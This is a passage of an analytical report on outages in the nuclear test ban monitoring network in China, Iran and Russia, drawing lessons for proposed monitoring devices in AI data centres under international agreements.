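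Continuous auxiliary data would therefore probably not make a magnitude 2.75 event routinely detectable by several stations, but it could give analysts who already know when to look a second or third recording. Kitov describes the auxiliary stations as already sending data continuously, and he used all available IMS stations in his search. If that is the general practice, the main change would be in how the IDC uses the data, and its analysts would have more work. The stations would also have to be more dependable. At the average availability of 2024, and assuming independent outages, Ala-Archa and Kurchatov would be sending data at the same time only about 71% of the time.

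### The closer stations outside the IMS

Stations in China's national earthquake network could help much more. By the same rough rule, a station 250 km from the event would record a signal nine times as strong as at PS23. With data from several such stations, analysts could locate the event far more precisely and compare its waves from different directions. The network's data are largely closed to outsiders, but Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have suitable recordings and that other countries should encourage China to share them.

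Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) show how useful one well-placed station can be. In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, they used data from a station in north-eastern China to look for small explosions in North Korea on five days in 2010 when another scientist thought the country might have tested a weapon.

Kazakhstan may have another useful recording. PS23 and a national station at Podgornoye both recorded a probable mining blast of magnitude 2.58 in January 2019, from about 670 and 710 km away, so Podgornoye may also have picked up the slightly larger event of June 2020. SWP writes that national stations recorded the June 2020 event, but does not name them.

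Better seismic data could show that the event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. Once the treaty is in force, a member state could ask China for an explanation or request an on-site inspection. Inspectors could look for an underground cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. A cavity might remain detectable long after most of the radioactive traces had decayed.

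Osugi also suggests that China could prevent such suspicions by using the treaty's voluntary system for reporting large chemical explosions. That system covers explosions of 300 tonnes or more, so a magnitude 2.75 mining blast would have been too small to qualify.

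## Iran: a certified station whose data stopped

Iran signed the treaty in 1996 and, like China, has not ratified it. But the Secretariat certified PS21, a primary seismic station near Tehran, about 15 years before any Chinese station. The station stopped sending data to Vienna within weeks, and by 2006 it was out of use.

The treaty assigns Iran four other stations. In March 2019, CTBTO (2019) listed two auxiliary seismic stations, AS46 and AS47, at Kerman and Shushtar in the south, as installed but not certified. Iran has never built the other two, the infrasound station IS29 and the radionuclide station RN36, and both were still on the research fellows' list of missing stations.

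### PS21 and its certificate

The International Institute of Earthquake Engineering and Seismology, an Iranian research institute, built PS21 under contract to the Secretariat. The station is near the village of Charan, 45 km north-west of Tehran, and has one three-component seismometer instead of an array.

CTBTO announced the certificate together with those of five stations in other countries. Its website dates the announcement to April 2008, but the latest work the announcement describes took place in November 2001. According to The Irish Times' *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing*, PS21 began working in December 2001. Stations are usually tested for months before certification, so this is probably the date of the certificate and not of the first data.

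### The halt in January 2002

Data from the station stopped at the end of January 2002, probably less than two months after certification. Disarmament Diplomacy's *CTBTO Marks Fifth Anniversary* (2002) reports that Wolfgang Hoffmann, then head of the Secretariat, made this public on 11 April and said it worried him. He hoped transmission would resume once the Iranian government had resolved parliament's question of whether the country was legally obliged to send data.

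Three days later Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Pirouz Hosseini, called the report "erroneous" and said Iran had always supplied data. He also denied that Iran had decided to stop, which could be literally true if officials were waiting for parliament. His claim that Iran had always supplied data is much harder to believe, because the Secretariat, the intended recipient, had received nothing for more than two months.

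The Commission's spokeswoman said she knew of no political reason for the halt. Disarmament Diplomacy suggested that parliament might have been reacting to the US decision in August 2001 to stop funding and taking part in preparations for on-site inspections. It quoted no Iranian politician making that connection. Parliament's legal doubts were justified in any case, since the treaty was not in force and Iran had no facility agreement.

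### Sanctions and the years after 2006

In 2015 Lassina Zerbo, by then head of the Secretariat, gave a different date and reason. He said the Iranian station had been inactive since 2006, when the Commission upgraded its network and sanctions made it difficult to take equipment into Iran, according to The Forward's *Israel and Iran Experts Cooperate on Nuclear Test Panel*. This implies that data resumed after April 2002, though neither side seems to have announced it. But Zerbo may have meant only that the station was never connected to the upgraded network.

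Sanctions cannot easily explain the halt in 2002, because the Secretariat had only just finished equipping the station. They better explain the years after December 2006, when the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, adding to older American export restrictions.

Iran still took part in the Commission's other work. Its experts joined an on-site inspection exercise in Jordan in late 2014, where they sat with Israeli colleagues at meals and discussions. Zerbo hoped to restart PS21 after Iran's nuclear agreement with the world powers in 2015. He also urged Iran to ratify the treaty, warning that a refusal would "leave room for the doubt" about its intentions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *UN official urges Iran to sign nuclear test ban treaty* (2015).

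### The accusation of spying

By then, at least one senior Iranian official had described the network as a threat. In December 2009 the Secretariat announced that PS44, a primary seismic station near Ashgabat in Turkmenistan, a few kilometres from the Iranian border, was complete. It had been sending data for more than a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBT Monitoring Station Completed Near Iran*.

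Abolfazl Zohrehvand, an adviser to Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, said the station was meant to monitor Iran and called the test ban an "espionage treaty". Fox News' *Iran accuses U.N. of using observatory on border as spy station* reports that he considered the treaty more dangerous than the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear facilities. According to RFE/RL, he also suggested that Iran had halted plans to build monitoring stations on its own territory. If so, that would help explain why IS29 and RN36 do not exist.

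The Commission's spokeswoman, Annika Thunborg, replied that the network was not aimed at any particular country. She said negotiators, including Iran's, had chosen the sites in the mid-1990s, and that the Turkmen station had nothing to do with recent reports about Iran's nuclear programme. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran irked by U.N. nuclear post just over border* (2009) also reports her saying that a station as far away as Bolivia had helped detect North Korea's tests.

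Zohrehvand was right that PS44 can monitor Iran, since a seismic station records strong enough waves from any direction. But its site was chosen before the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme began. A seismic station can record an explosion but, unlike an inspector, it cannot show whether a factory is enriching uranium. Keeping PS21 disconnected gives Iran little protection even against seismic monitoring, because stations in other countries still record large events in Iran.

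### "Not active" in Iran

In February 2018 the United States removed one obstacle to reconnecting the stations. Al-Monitor (2018) reported that Deputy Secretary of State John Sullivan had signed a waiver allowing an American company to export satellite dishes, broadband networks and wireless equipment for them. The Commission had asked for this equipment, according to Financial Tribune's *Iran’s Nuclear Activities Not Being Monitored by CTBTO*, so it evidently still hoped to receive Iranian data.

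Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Bahram Qasemi, rejected the report. He said the organisation had no "active center or monitoring equipment" in Iran and was receiving no information from the country, because Iran had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

Qasemi was right that the Al-Monitor report contained errors. According to Financial Tribune's summary, it said Iran had three certified stations and three more on the way, but the CTBTO's list a year later showed one certified, two installed and two planned. The report also said the stations gave Washington "a live, independent channel to watch" Iran's nuclear activity, which was likely to confirm Iranian suspicions.

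His statement is compatible with PS21's certificate, which shows only that the station once met the requirements, not that it still transmits. His legal explanation is less convincing, because Iran had not ratified the treaty when PS21 was sending data either, and the United States and China host working stations without having ratified it.

Qasemi's answer also weakens the case that sanctions were the main cause of the missing data. He presented the gap as the normal result of Iran's legal position and did not blame American export rules, though the waiver had just shown that they were a real obstacle. Sanctions may have prevented repairs for years, but by 2018 the government was not publicly asking for repairs.

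### The earthquakes of 5 October 2024

On 5 October 2024 an earthquake struck near Aradan in Semnan province, about 100 km from Tehran. Four days earlier Iran had fired missiles at Israel, and many people expected Israel to attack Iranian nuclear sites in return. Suspicions spread online that Iran had tested a nuclear weapon (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Experts Dismiss Speculation Over Iran Nuclear Testing*). The first claims appeared 17 minutes after the earthquake, according to SpaceWar.

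The Commission published its analysis on 7 October. It had used data from more than 25 stations to examine two events that day, with magnitudes of 4.0 and 4.2, and found both consistent with previous earthquakes in the area. It compared them with earthquakes of magnitude 4.2 in August 2015 and 4.1 in January 2018 (CTBTO, 2024). Iran also dismissed the rumour.

CTBTO places both events in northern Semnan, but the coordinates it gives for the first are about 500 km south-east of the second, so either the description or the coordinates must be wrong. The error does not affect the answer to the rumour, which concerned the second event, at 22:45 local time. That event's coordinates match Aradan.

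Stations outside Iran were sufficient because the earthquake was fairly large. In the 2026 collection published by CTBTO, Jafar Yaghoubi and Abdulla Alkaabi, research fellows from Iran and the United Arab Emirates, put the region's detection threshold at about magnitude 3.25. The waves from a magnitude 4.2 event are about nine times as large as those at the threshold. On the scale of NORSAR's 2007 map, an explosion of that magnitude would have a yield of about 640 tonnes, a little above the 500 tonnes at which the Commission is confident of identifying a test.

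Recordings from many directions also helped to identify the type of event, which the single array at Makanchi could not do for the June 2020 event near Lop Nur. A seismological study reported by SpaceWar used these recordings to identify a reverse fault, in which one block of rock slides up over another as the Arabian and Eurasian plates collide. This is stronger evidence than the Commission's phrase "consistent with previous earthquakes", which does not by itself exclude other causes.

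PS21 was only about 150 km from the earthquake and would have recorded it very clearly. Its data could have improved the estimated location but would have added little about the depth, which Kuramitsu gives as 10 km. Yaghoubi and Alkaabi write that seismologists can confidently call an event an earthquake if it is deeper than 10 km, because nuclear tests take place much closer to the surface. On a straight path to PS21, waves from 10 km down travel only about 300 metres farther than waves from the surface. They arrive about 0.05 seconds later, a difference too small to separate from uncertainty about how fast waves travel through the rock.

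Data from Iran's own station might also have done less to end the rumour than data from 25 stations elsewhere. Even if the Iranian data were digitally signed, sceptics would have had reason to prefer instruments that Iran did not control.

### Where stations abroad are not enough

The network should detect a smaller explosion in Iran, between magnitude 3.25 and about 4.1 (roughly 70 to 500 tonnes on the map's scale), but may not be able to identify it. Below that range, it may not detect the explosion at all. Setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity would raise both limits.

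The table shows how much stronger a signal from the Aradan area would be at PS21 than at PS44 in Turkmenistan. It uses approximate distances and the same rough rule as for Lop Nur, that waves weaken with the square of the distance.

| Station | Distance from the earthquake | Signal compared with PS44 |
|---|---:|---:|
| PS21 Charan | 150 km | 15 times |
| Shushtar (auxiliary) | 500 km | 1.4 times |
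| PS44 near Ashgabat, Turkmenistan | 590 km | 1 |
| Kerman (auxiliary) | 700 km | 0.7 times |

A signal 15 times as strong corresponds to a difference of almost 1.2 magnitude units, so PS21 could record much smaller events near Tehran than PS44. This would help most when analysts already knew what time to check, as in the Indian case of 1998. Routine detection would improve less because it usually requires three stations.

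The two auxiliary stations could provide some of the missing recordings. Yaghoubi and Alkaabi estimate that continuous data from all 120 auxiliary stations would lower the detection threshold in critical regions by 0.25 to 0.5 magnitude units. In Iran, the smallest detectable explosion would fall from 67 tonnes to about 20 to 37. NORSAR's experiment at Lop Nur showed a smaller gain of about 0.2 units from combining stations. Iran would also first have to let its own auxiliary stations transmit.

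Analysts identify earthquakes partly by comparing them with earlier ones recorded at the same station. If PS21 was inactive from 2006, the archive in Vienna has no recordings from it of the 2015 and 2018 earthquakes. Even if the station had been back in service by October 2024, analysts could not have used its data to compare that month's event with the earlier ones, unless Iran had kept the older recordings and shared them.

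RN36 may be a greater loss than PS21, because seismic data cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive gas from a test in Iran might have to travel about 2,500 km to reach a station. In a steady wind of 10 metres per second, that would take almost three days and leave about 68% of the xenon-133 but only 0.5% of the xenon-135. At a station 250 km away, about 59% of the xenon-135 would remain. If gas escaped and the wind carried it to a nearby station with noble gas equipment, that station's data would therefore be much more likely to distinguish a test from a medical isotope factory.

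The Commission's spokeswoman was too confident when she said, after PS21's data stopped in 2002, that if anything happened in Iran, "we would know it immediately". According to Abdulla's *UN nuclear watchdog admits it can’t catch every nuclear test*, Robert Floyd, the current head of the Secretariat, told reporters in April 2026 that his organisation was "way less confident" about explosions below 500 tonnes. By then, detecting a test in Iran had become more urgent, because the United States and Israel had attacked the country on 28 February and a ceasefire on 8 April had not ended fears of a secret Iranian test.

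### Iran's position in 2026

In a statement to the Commission on 15 June 2026, Iran expressed "strong support" for the treaty and said the nuclear-weapon states had the main responsibility for bringing it into force (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom*, 2026). It objected to treating the test ban as merely a way to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It called the claim that Iran was developing such weapons a false pretext for the war, and cited a religious ruling against them by its supreme leader, whom the attacks had killed.

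The statement did not mention PS21, but it explained why Iran opposes treating the monitoring system as if the treaty already applied. It said the Secretariat "must remain provisional in nature" and must not anticipate the treaty's implementation, because otherwise some nuclear-weapon states might have less reason to ratify.

This argument has some force, since the United States already has access to the network's data without having ratified the treaty. But Iran has the same access, and the loss of its data has not led any nuclear power to ratify. Both sides can cite the 1996 resolution, which lets the Commission operate the network provisionally but does not oblige Iran to send data.

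There is no public sign that PS21 has started transmitting again. If CTBTO still counts it among the 45 certified primary seismic stations when calculating data availability, its missing data lowers their average by 2.2 percentage points, almost a fifth of the shortfall in 2024. Restarting it would probably require new equipment and revalidation as well as Iran's consent.

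## Russia: stations that went silent after the August 2019 explosion

Russia had ratified the treaty by August 2019, and its facility agreement had been in force for more than 12 years. That month five of its seven working radionuclide stations stopped sending data within days of an explosion at the Nyonoksa naval missile range on the White Sea. The explosion released radioactive material but was not a nuclear test. Data from the stations could therefore have revealed details of a weapon that the treaty does not ban.

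### The explosion on 8 August

The explosion happened at about 9:00 Moscow time and killed at least five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear agency. In Severodvinsk, a city about 25 km away, radiation rose from the normal 0.11 microsieverts per hour to about 2 around midday and returned to normal by 14:00, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. The midday level was lower than the hourly dose a passenger receives on a transatlantic flight.

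On 10 August Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". This suggested a nuclear battery, which uses the heat of radioactive decay. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California instead concluded from satellite images and ship movements that Russia had been testing the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August.

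In October 2019, the American official Thomas DiNanno told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a missile from the seabed. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) also concludes that an accidental chain reaction during the recovery caused the deaths.

### Five stations stop sending data

On 10 August the Commission announced that four of the network's stations, one seismic and three infrasound, had recorded an event coinciding with the explosion, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. Their recordings could help establish when and where the explosion happened, but not what it released into the air.

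Data from radionuclide stations could have resolved that question. Dubna and Kirov, the two Russian stations closest to Nyonoksa, are each a little under 900 km from the range. Both stopped transmitting the same day. The table compares the interruptions with a simulation of the plume that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the Secretariat, published on 18 August.

| Station | Simulated arrival of the plume (UTC) | Stopped sending | Resumed |
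|---|---|---|---|
| RN61 Dubna, near Moscow | 10 August, 12:00 | 10 August | After 21 August, date unknown |
| RN54 Kirov, European Russia | 11 August, 12:00 | 10 August | After 21 August, date unknown |
| RN59 Zalesovo, southern Siberia | 13 August, 18:00 | 13 August | Date unknown |
| RN57 Bilibino, far north-east | Outside the map | 13 August | By 20 August |
| RN56 Peleduy, eastern Siberia | Not given | By 13 August | By 20 August |
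| RN58 Ussuriysk, Pacific coast | Not in the path | Kept sending | – |
| RN60 Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky, Pacific coast | Not in the path | Kept sending | – |

Early reports counted four silent stations because the Commission had not mentioned Peleduy. TASS, the Russian news agency, noted that Peleduy's outage became public only when Zerbo announced that the station was working again.

### What the Commission and Russia said

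Zerbo first described the interruptions at Dubna and Kirov as "technical problems" that the Secretariat was discussing with the operators. On 19 August a Commission spokeswoman told Reuters that Russian officials had reported "communication and network issues". The next day Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed and were sending their missing data. He praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation", according to Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019).

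Russia's tone changed that day, when the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that handing over data was voluntary and that the Commission's mandate "does not cover development of any types of weapons". *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reported that the Commission's spokesperson agreed that data sharing was "not binding". However, Russia's facility agreement was a separate commitment.

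Ryabkov's argument about the mandate had some merit, and Zerbo himself described the subject as detection "beyond" the test ban. But a radionuclide station samples the air every day, regardless of the source of any radioactivity. If a host is allowed to withhold data whenever it decides that an event is not a nuclear test, other states cannot check that decision.

Russia made a similar argument to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had asked about the accident under a 1986 convention on early notification. According to Webb, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for peaceful use.

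### Were the missing data supplied?

Peleduy and Bilibino supplied their August data. *Frustrations Surface at CTBT Conference* (Bugos, 2019) confirmed this in November but did not mention the other three stations. *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (Meduza, 2019) reported on 21 August that Dubna and Kirov were still disconnected. It also listed the station in the Altai region (Zalesovo) as working again, but Zerbo had named Bilibino instead. The Commission does not appear to have announced when Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo resumed or whether it received their August data.

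These were the three stations the plume was most likely to reach. If the fault affected only their communications, they could have kept collecting filters and stored the results. Russia could then have supported its explanation by sending all the results once the connection worked again. Signatory states have access to the Commission's data and should know whether Russia did so.

Late data are also less convincing than data sent on time, because a week's delay lets the operator look at the results before deciding whether to release them.

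### Technical fault or deliberate withholding?

A fault at one or two stations would not have been remarkable, but five went quiet within days of each other. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that this would happen through independent failures.

If each of the seven stations were out of action 5% of the time, the most that the Commission's requirements allow, and the outages were independent, the chance of at least five being out on a given day would be roughly 6 in a million. If each were out 10% of the time, the chance would still be only about 1 in 5,700.

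This makes five unrelated faults very unlikely, but it does not exclude a single fault in equipment that the stations share. Such a fault would have to stop Dubna and Kirov on 10 August and at least two other stations three days later, but leave the two on the Pacific coast working. It should probably also have affected other types of station. The treaty places an infrasound station at Dubna, and both seismic and infrasound stations at Zalesovo, but the reports mention only radionuclide stations going silent. The stations may have used separate connections, so this is not conclusive.

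The main evidence that Russia deliberately withheld data is that the silent stations lay in the plume's path. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) quotes several experts who thought Russia had switched these stations off. The Defence Ministry could have done this because it ran the stations, and it also ran the missile test.

A radionuclide station needs two or three days to produce a result, so the timing is less simple than the experts' comments suggest. The plume was due at Dubna at midday on 10 August, so Vienna would have received the first full result showing it on about 12 or 13 August. For Zalesovo, the date would have been about 15 or 16 August.

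Russia could therefore have cut the connection later and still kept the results secret. Officials may have acted early as a precaution. They may also have stopped the air pumps before the plume arrived, to leave no contaminated filter for a laboratory to examine later. Anne Pellegrino, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, thought the stations had probably kept recording without sending the results. Peleduy and Bilibino evidently had, since they later supplied the missing data.

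Peleduy and Bilibino fit the theory of deliberate withholding less well because they are far from Nyonoksa. But Meduza describes part of the plume moving north towards the Krasnoyarsk region and then east, and the University of Vienna thought it might have reached Bilibino between 15 and 18 August. Russia could have disconnected both stations in case the plume reached them, then released their data after finding nothing sensitive.

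Deliberate withholding is a much more likely explanation than technical problems for the silence of Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo. It is also plausible for the other two stations, though the evidence is weaker. In its public statements that August, the Commission repeated Russia's technical explanation and did not accuse it of withholding data.

### What the filters could have revealed

On 26 August Russia's weather service published some of the information that the stations might have provided. It had found the radioactive isotopes strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in samples from Severodvinsk, according to Reuters' *Russia Finds Radioactive Isotopes in Test Samples After Accident in Severodvinsk* (2019). Pollack considers them confirmation that nuclear fission had taken place, which a battery powered by natural radioactive decay would not explain.

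According to the University of Vienna, it is unclear why the samples contained only these four isotopes. One possible reason is that all of them form when very short-lived krypton and xenon gases decay. Gas could have escaped from the reactor while most of the solid material stayed in place or fell into the sea.

The plume reached Dubna 54 hours after the explosion. By then, about 88% of the barium-140, which particulate stations are designed to detect, would have remained, but only 2% of the strontium-91 and practically none of the barium-139. Dubna was therefore well suited to finding evidence of fission, provided enough barium-140 reached it.

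The weather service's announcement weakens the idea that Russia was determined to hide that fission had occurred, but Russia could still have had a motive to hide the missile's design. Pollack writes that the four isotopes reveal little beyond fission, while a full set of measurements might have shown which other materials were in the engine. He also suggests that the government may simply have wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* reports that the weather service's statement was later deleted.

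### Could stations in other countries fill the gap?

Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, told Reuters that the network was "too dense for one country withholding data to hide an event". That was true of the explosion, which four stations had recorded. If he also meant that Russia could not hide the composition of the plume, he was too confident, because the plume stayed almost entirely over Russia for ten days in Zerbo's simulation.

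Norway's nuclear safety authority found traces of radioactive iodine in air collected near the Russian border between 9 and 12 August. It could not link the iodine to the accident, and its stations detect such traces six to eight times a year. The wind at Nyonoksa was also blowing away from Norway.

By 18 August, the simulated plume had reached only one foreign IMS station, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia. More than half of the barium-140 and about a quarter of any xenon-133 would have remained, but ten days of mixing with clean air would have made both much harder to detect. The Commission did not publish Ulaanbaatar's results.

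Meduza also considered stations in northern China well placed to analyse the plume, but China's radionuclide stations were only just resuming transmission that month. The Russian and Chinese interruptions therefore weakened coverage of the same region at almost the same time.

### How the gap became evidence

The stations that stopped sending data after the Nyonoksa explosion were the ones most likely to detect its plume. Outsiders could compare the gap in the data with other evidence. Waveform stations had recorded the explosion, local measurements showed that radiation had escaped, and weather data indicated where the plume would go.

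Lewis wrote that "making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification". Russia disconnected only some of its stations, which gave outsiders a pattern to interpret. An interruption at all seven would have fitted the official explanation of a network problem better. The pattern could suggest that Russia had something to hide, but not whether the explosion involved a reactor or a nuclear battery.

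The Commission itself made this evidence public. Zerbo published the simulation ten days after the explosion, and his staff gave the dates of four interruptions the next day. By comparison, the Commission's account of the Chinese interruption that ended in August 2019 did not appear in the press until April 2020.

Publicity may have helped to restore the data, since Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again within two days of Zerbo's first message. The Secretariat was also talking to the operators privately, so it is hard to know which had more effect. Neither approach brought back the more important stations, Dubna and Kirov, that week.

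Publicity also risked Russia's cooperation, which the Commission needs to run one of the largest national groups of stations. Webb reports that Russia accused the Commission of meddling by sharing information with the public. Zerbo may have praised the operators to protect that relationship. Ukrinform's *Ukraine concerned about lack of data after radioactive incident in Russia* shows that other governments could also put pressure on Russia, with less risk to the Secretariat's access.

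### After Russia withdrew its ratification

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, which left it only a signatory, like the United States and China. It did not disconnect its stations. The following month the CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data* announced that AS92, an auxiliary seismic station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk on the Pacific coast, was working and certified. It was the last of Russia's 32 facilities (31 stations and a laboratory).

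AS92 had taken 13 years. Construction began in May 2021, stopped that September over a permit to clear trees, and resumed in May 2023 after more than a year of negotiations. Workers later had to pause again to transplant protected plants. Installation was complete in August 2023, before Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty, so the station is not evidence of a new commitment. But Russia did allow the station to be certified and to send data afterwards.

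The Commission also continued its maintenance work, and in February 2024 it invited bids to design and carry out an infrastructure upgrade at PS34, the primary seismic station at Norilsk in northern Siberia. CTBTO's *Design, Upgrade of Infrastructure and Support Services* (2024) relies on the 2005 facility agreement for exemption from indirect taxes and customs duties, so the Commission still treated the agreement as valid. Only Russian companies could bid, whereas a Canadian company had helped to build AS92. The document gives no reason for the restriction, which could reflect security rules, sanctions or practical difficulties.

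The CTBTO and Russia stayed in contact in other ways. The Secretariat trained Russian station operators at Dubna in 2025, and in May 2026 the CTBTO published research papers from a fellowship it runs with a Moscow think tank. All 32 Russian facilities are still listed as certified.

Bugos reported that in September 2019 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said the country would observe its moratorium on nuclear testing only as long as "other nuclear states follow the same line". This condition doesn't cover data sharing, so if the United States carried out its plan to resume testing, Russia could start testing again and still keep its stations connected. But it would then have a much stronger reason to withhold data than it had in 2019.

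A nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya would be difficult to hide from the seismic arrays in Norway and Finland, but Russia could more easily withhold air samples collected on its own territory. The same problem could return without a nuclear test, because Russia has flown the Burevestnik again, from Novaya Zemlya, and another accident could release a plume over Russian territory. RN55, the radionuclide station at Norilsk, was still under construction in 2019 and is now certified. Zerbo's simulation showed the 2019 plume reaching Norilsk between 15 and 18 August, so the new station could help fill the gap in coverage if the Defence Ministry let it transmit.

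## Monitoring devices in AI data centres: where the comparison holds and where it fails

Some researchers want states to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement. Monitoring devices would help check compliance in data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI models. Like a radionuclide station in Russia, such a device would stand on the territory of the state it monitors. No such agreement exists yet, so any comparison is between untested designs and a network with 30 years of history.

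*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of them from 2025. Seven of the eight would use inspectors, and four would also use both monitoring features inside the chips and separate devices outside them.

The proposals follow different models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on the test ban's network to propose a "Global AI Monitoring Network". This would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would follow up anything unusual.

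### Three designs

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device placed where a data centre's network meets the outside world. The device computes hashes of all data entering or leaving, which are short codes that change if the data change. The monitoring state receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. The monitoring state can later pick any hash and require the host to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to the monitoring state.

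Each side supplies some of the device's parts and can watch what the other side's parts do. Checks are needed on only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handles. The design still needs practical testing, and it works only if separate physical monitoring confirms that the data centre has no other connection.

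*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting devices closer to the chips. Some would measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and others would record samples of the data passing between servers. Analysts would check whether the host's declared work accounts for what the devices recorded. Using one sensor per chip would mean making and installing millions of them, while using one per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

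A simpler method checks only where a chip is. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains that a computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km away. Fist says the chip maker Nvidia has already implemented this method.

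| | IMS station | Gateway | Sensors near the chips | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Ground motion, sound or radioactive material | Hashes of data entering and leaving | Power use and other signals, or samples of data | Time a chip takes to reply |
| Where it sits | At a site listed in the treaty | At the edge of the data centre's network | Beside chips, servers or racks | In the chip |
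| Who builds it | A contractor, to the Commission's requirements | Both sides supply parts | Makers working to a jointly vetted design | The chip maker |
| Who checks it | The Secretariat | Each side watches the other's parts | Both sides, by examining random samples | No joint procedure described |
| Who keeps it running | The host's operator | Both sides, while the host stores the data | The host, with inspections by the other side | The chip's owner |

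The AI proposals rarely discuss individual IMS stations, so the lessons in the next four parts are this report's inferences from the stations' record unless they are attributed to a named author.

### Choosing sites

Because a distant station can detect an explosion, the negotiators of the test ban could spread stations around the globe and even let the nuclear powers keep them away from test sites. Negotiators of an AI agreement could not make that concession, because a gateway or power sensor monitors only the data centre it is attached to. The devices would have to be installed in the most sensitive data centres.

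A fixed list of sites would also go out of date as companies built new data centres. A rule covering every site above a certain size would work better. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a similar principle, that any capacity large enough for a violation must be under control. They cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. That is not far from the number of IMS stations, although each data centre might need many devices.

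A state's refusal to host devices would matter more for data centres than it does in the IMS. When India withdrew its four stations, coverage of South Asia weakened, but other stations still detected its large test in 1998. A state that kept devices out of one large data centre would leave it entirely unmonitored.

### Certifying devices before a dispute

The Secretariat can certify a seismic station on its own because the station reveals fairly little about its host. But a device in a data centre sits next to commercial and military secrets, and Baker and colleagues warn that it could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They want both sides to agree on a simple, open design. The host would scan the devices and take some apart, and the monitoring side would inspect a random sample of the devices' sealed cases.

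No body yet does for these devices what the Secretariat does for stations. The nearest equivalent is a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, which Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes. A government-funded team there controls the test plan, tries to break the monitoring methods and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building its own pilot system.

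Certification would have to begin long before a dispute. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, speaking in the same discussion as Fist, thinks securing devices against a determined state will take well over a year. If this requires new chips, Fist expects them to take at least two years to make up most of the world's supply, even if the design is already finished.

Certificates would also need frequent review. A seismometer can do the same job for decades, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision.

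Certification does not guarantee that a device stays connected, as Iran's station PS21 showed, so an AI agreement would need a separate, binding duty to keep devices running from the first day.

### Operation by the host

The gateway would in one respect give the host less freedom than a station does. In August 2019, Russia could examine its delayed radionuclide results before deciding whether to release them. With the gateway, the hashes would leave the data centre almost immediately, so the host could not change the records later without being found out, though it could still refuse to hand over the data behind a hash.

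Ordinary faults would be a bigger problem because there would be so many devices. If a million sensors all met the IMS standard of 98% availability, an average of 20,000 would be offline at any moment. The agreement would need to specify how many offline sensors are allowed at one site, and who repairs them. The owners of large data centres can probably afford repairs more easily than Indonesia's meteorological agency can, but contracts and customs could delay repairs there too.

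### Response to missing data

Several AI proposals are much stricter than the test ban treaty, which does not treat a gap in the data as evidence of a test. Baker and colleagues write that a refusal to cooperate could be presumed to indicate a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off hardware wherever monitoring cannot provide assurance, and checking continuously that it stays off. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

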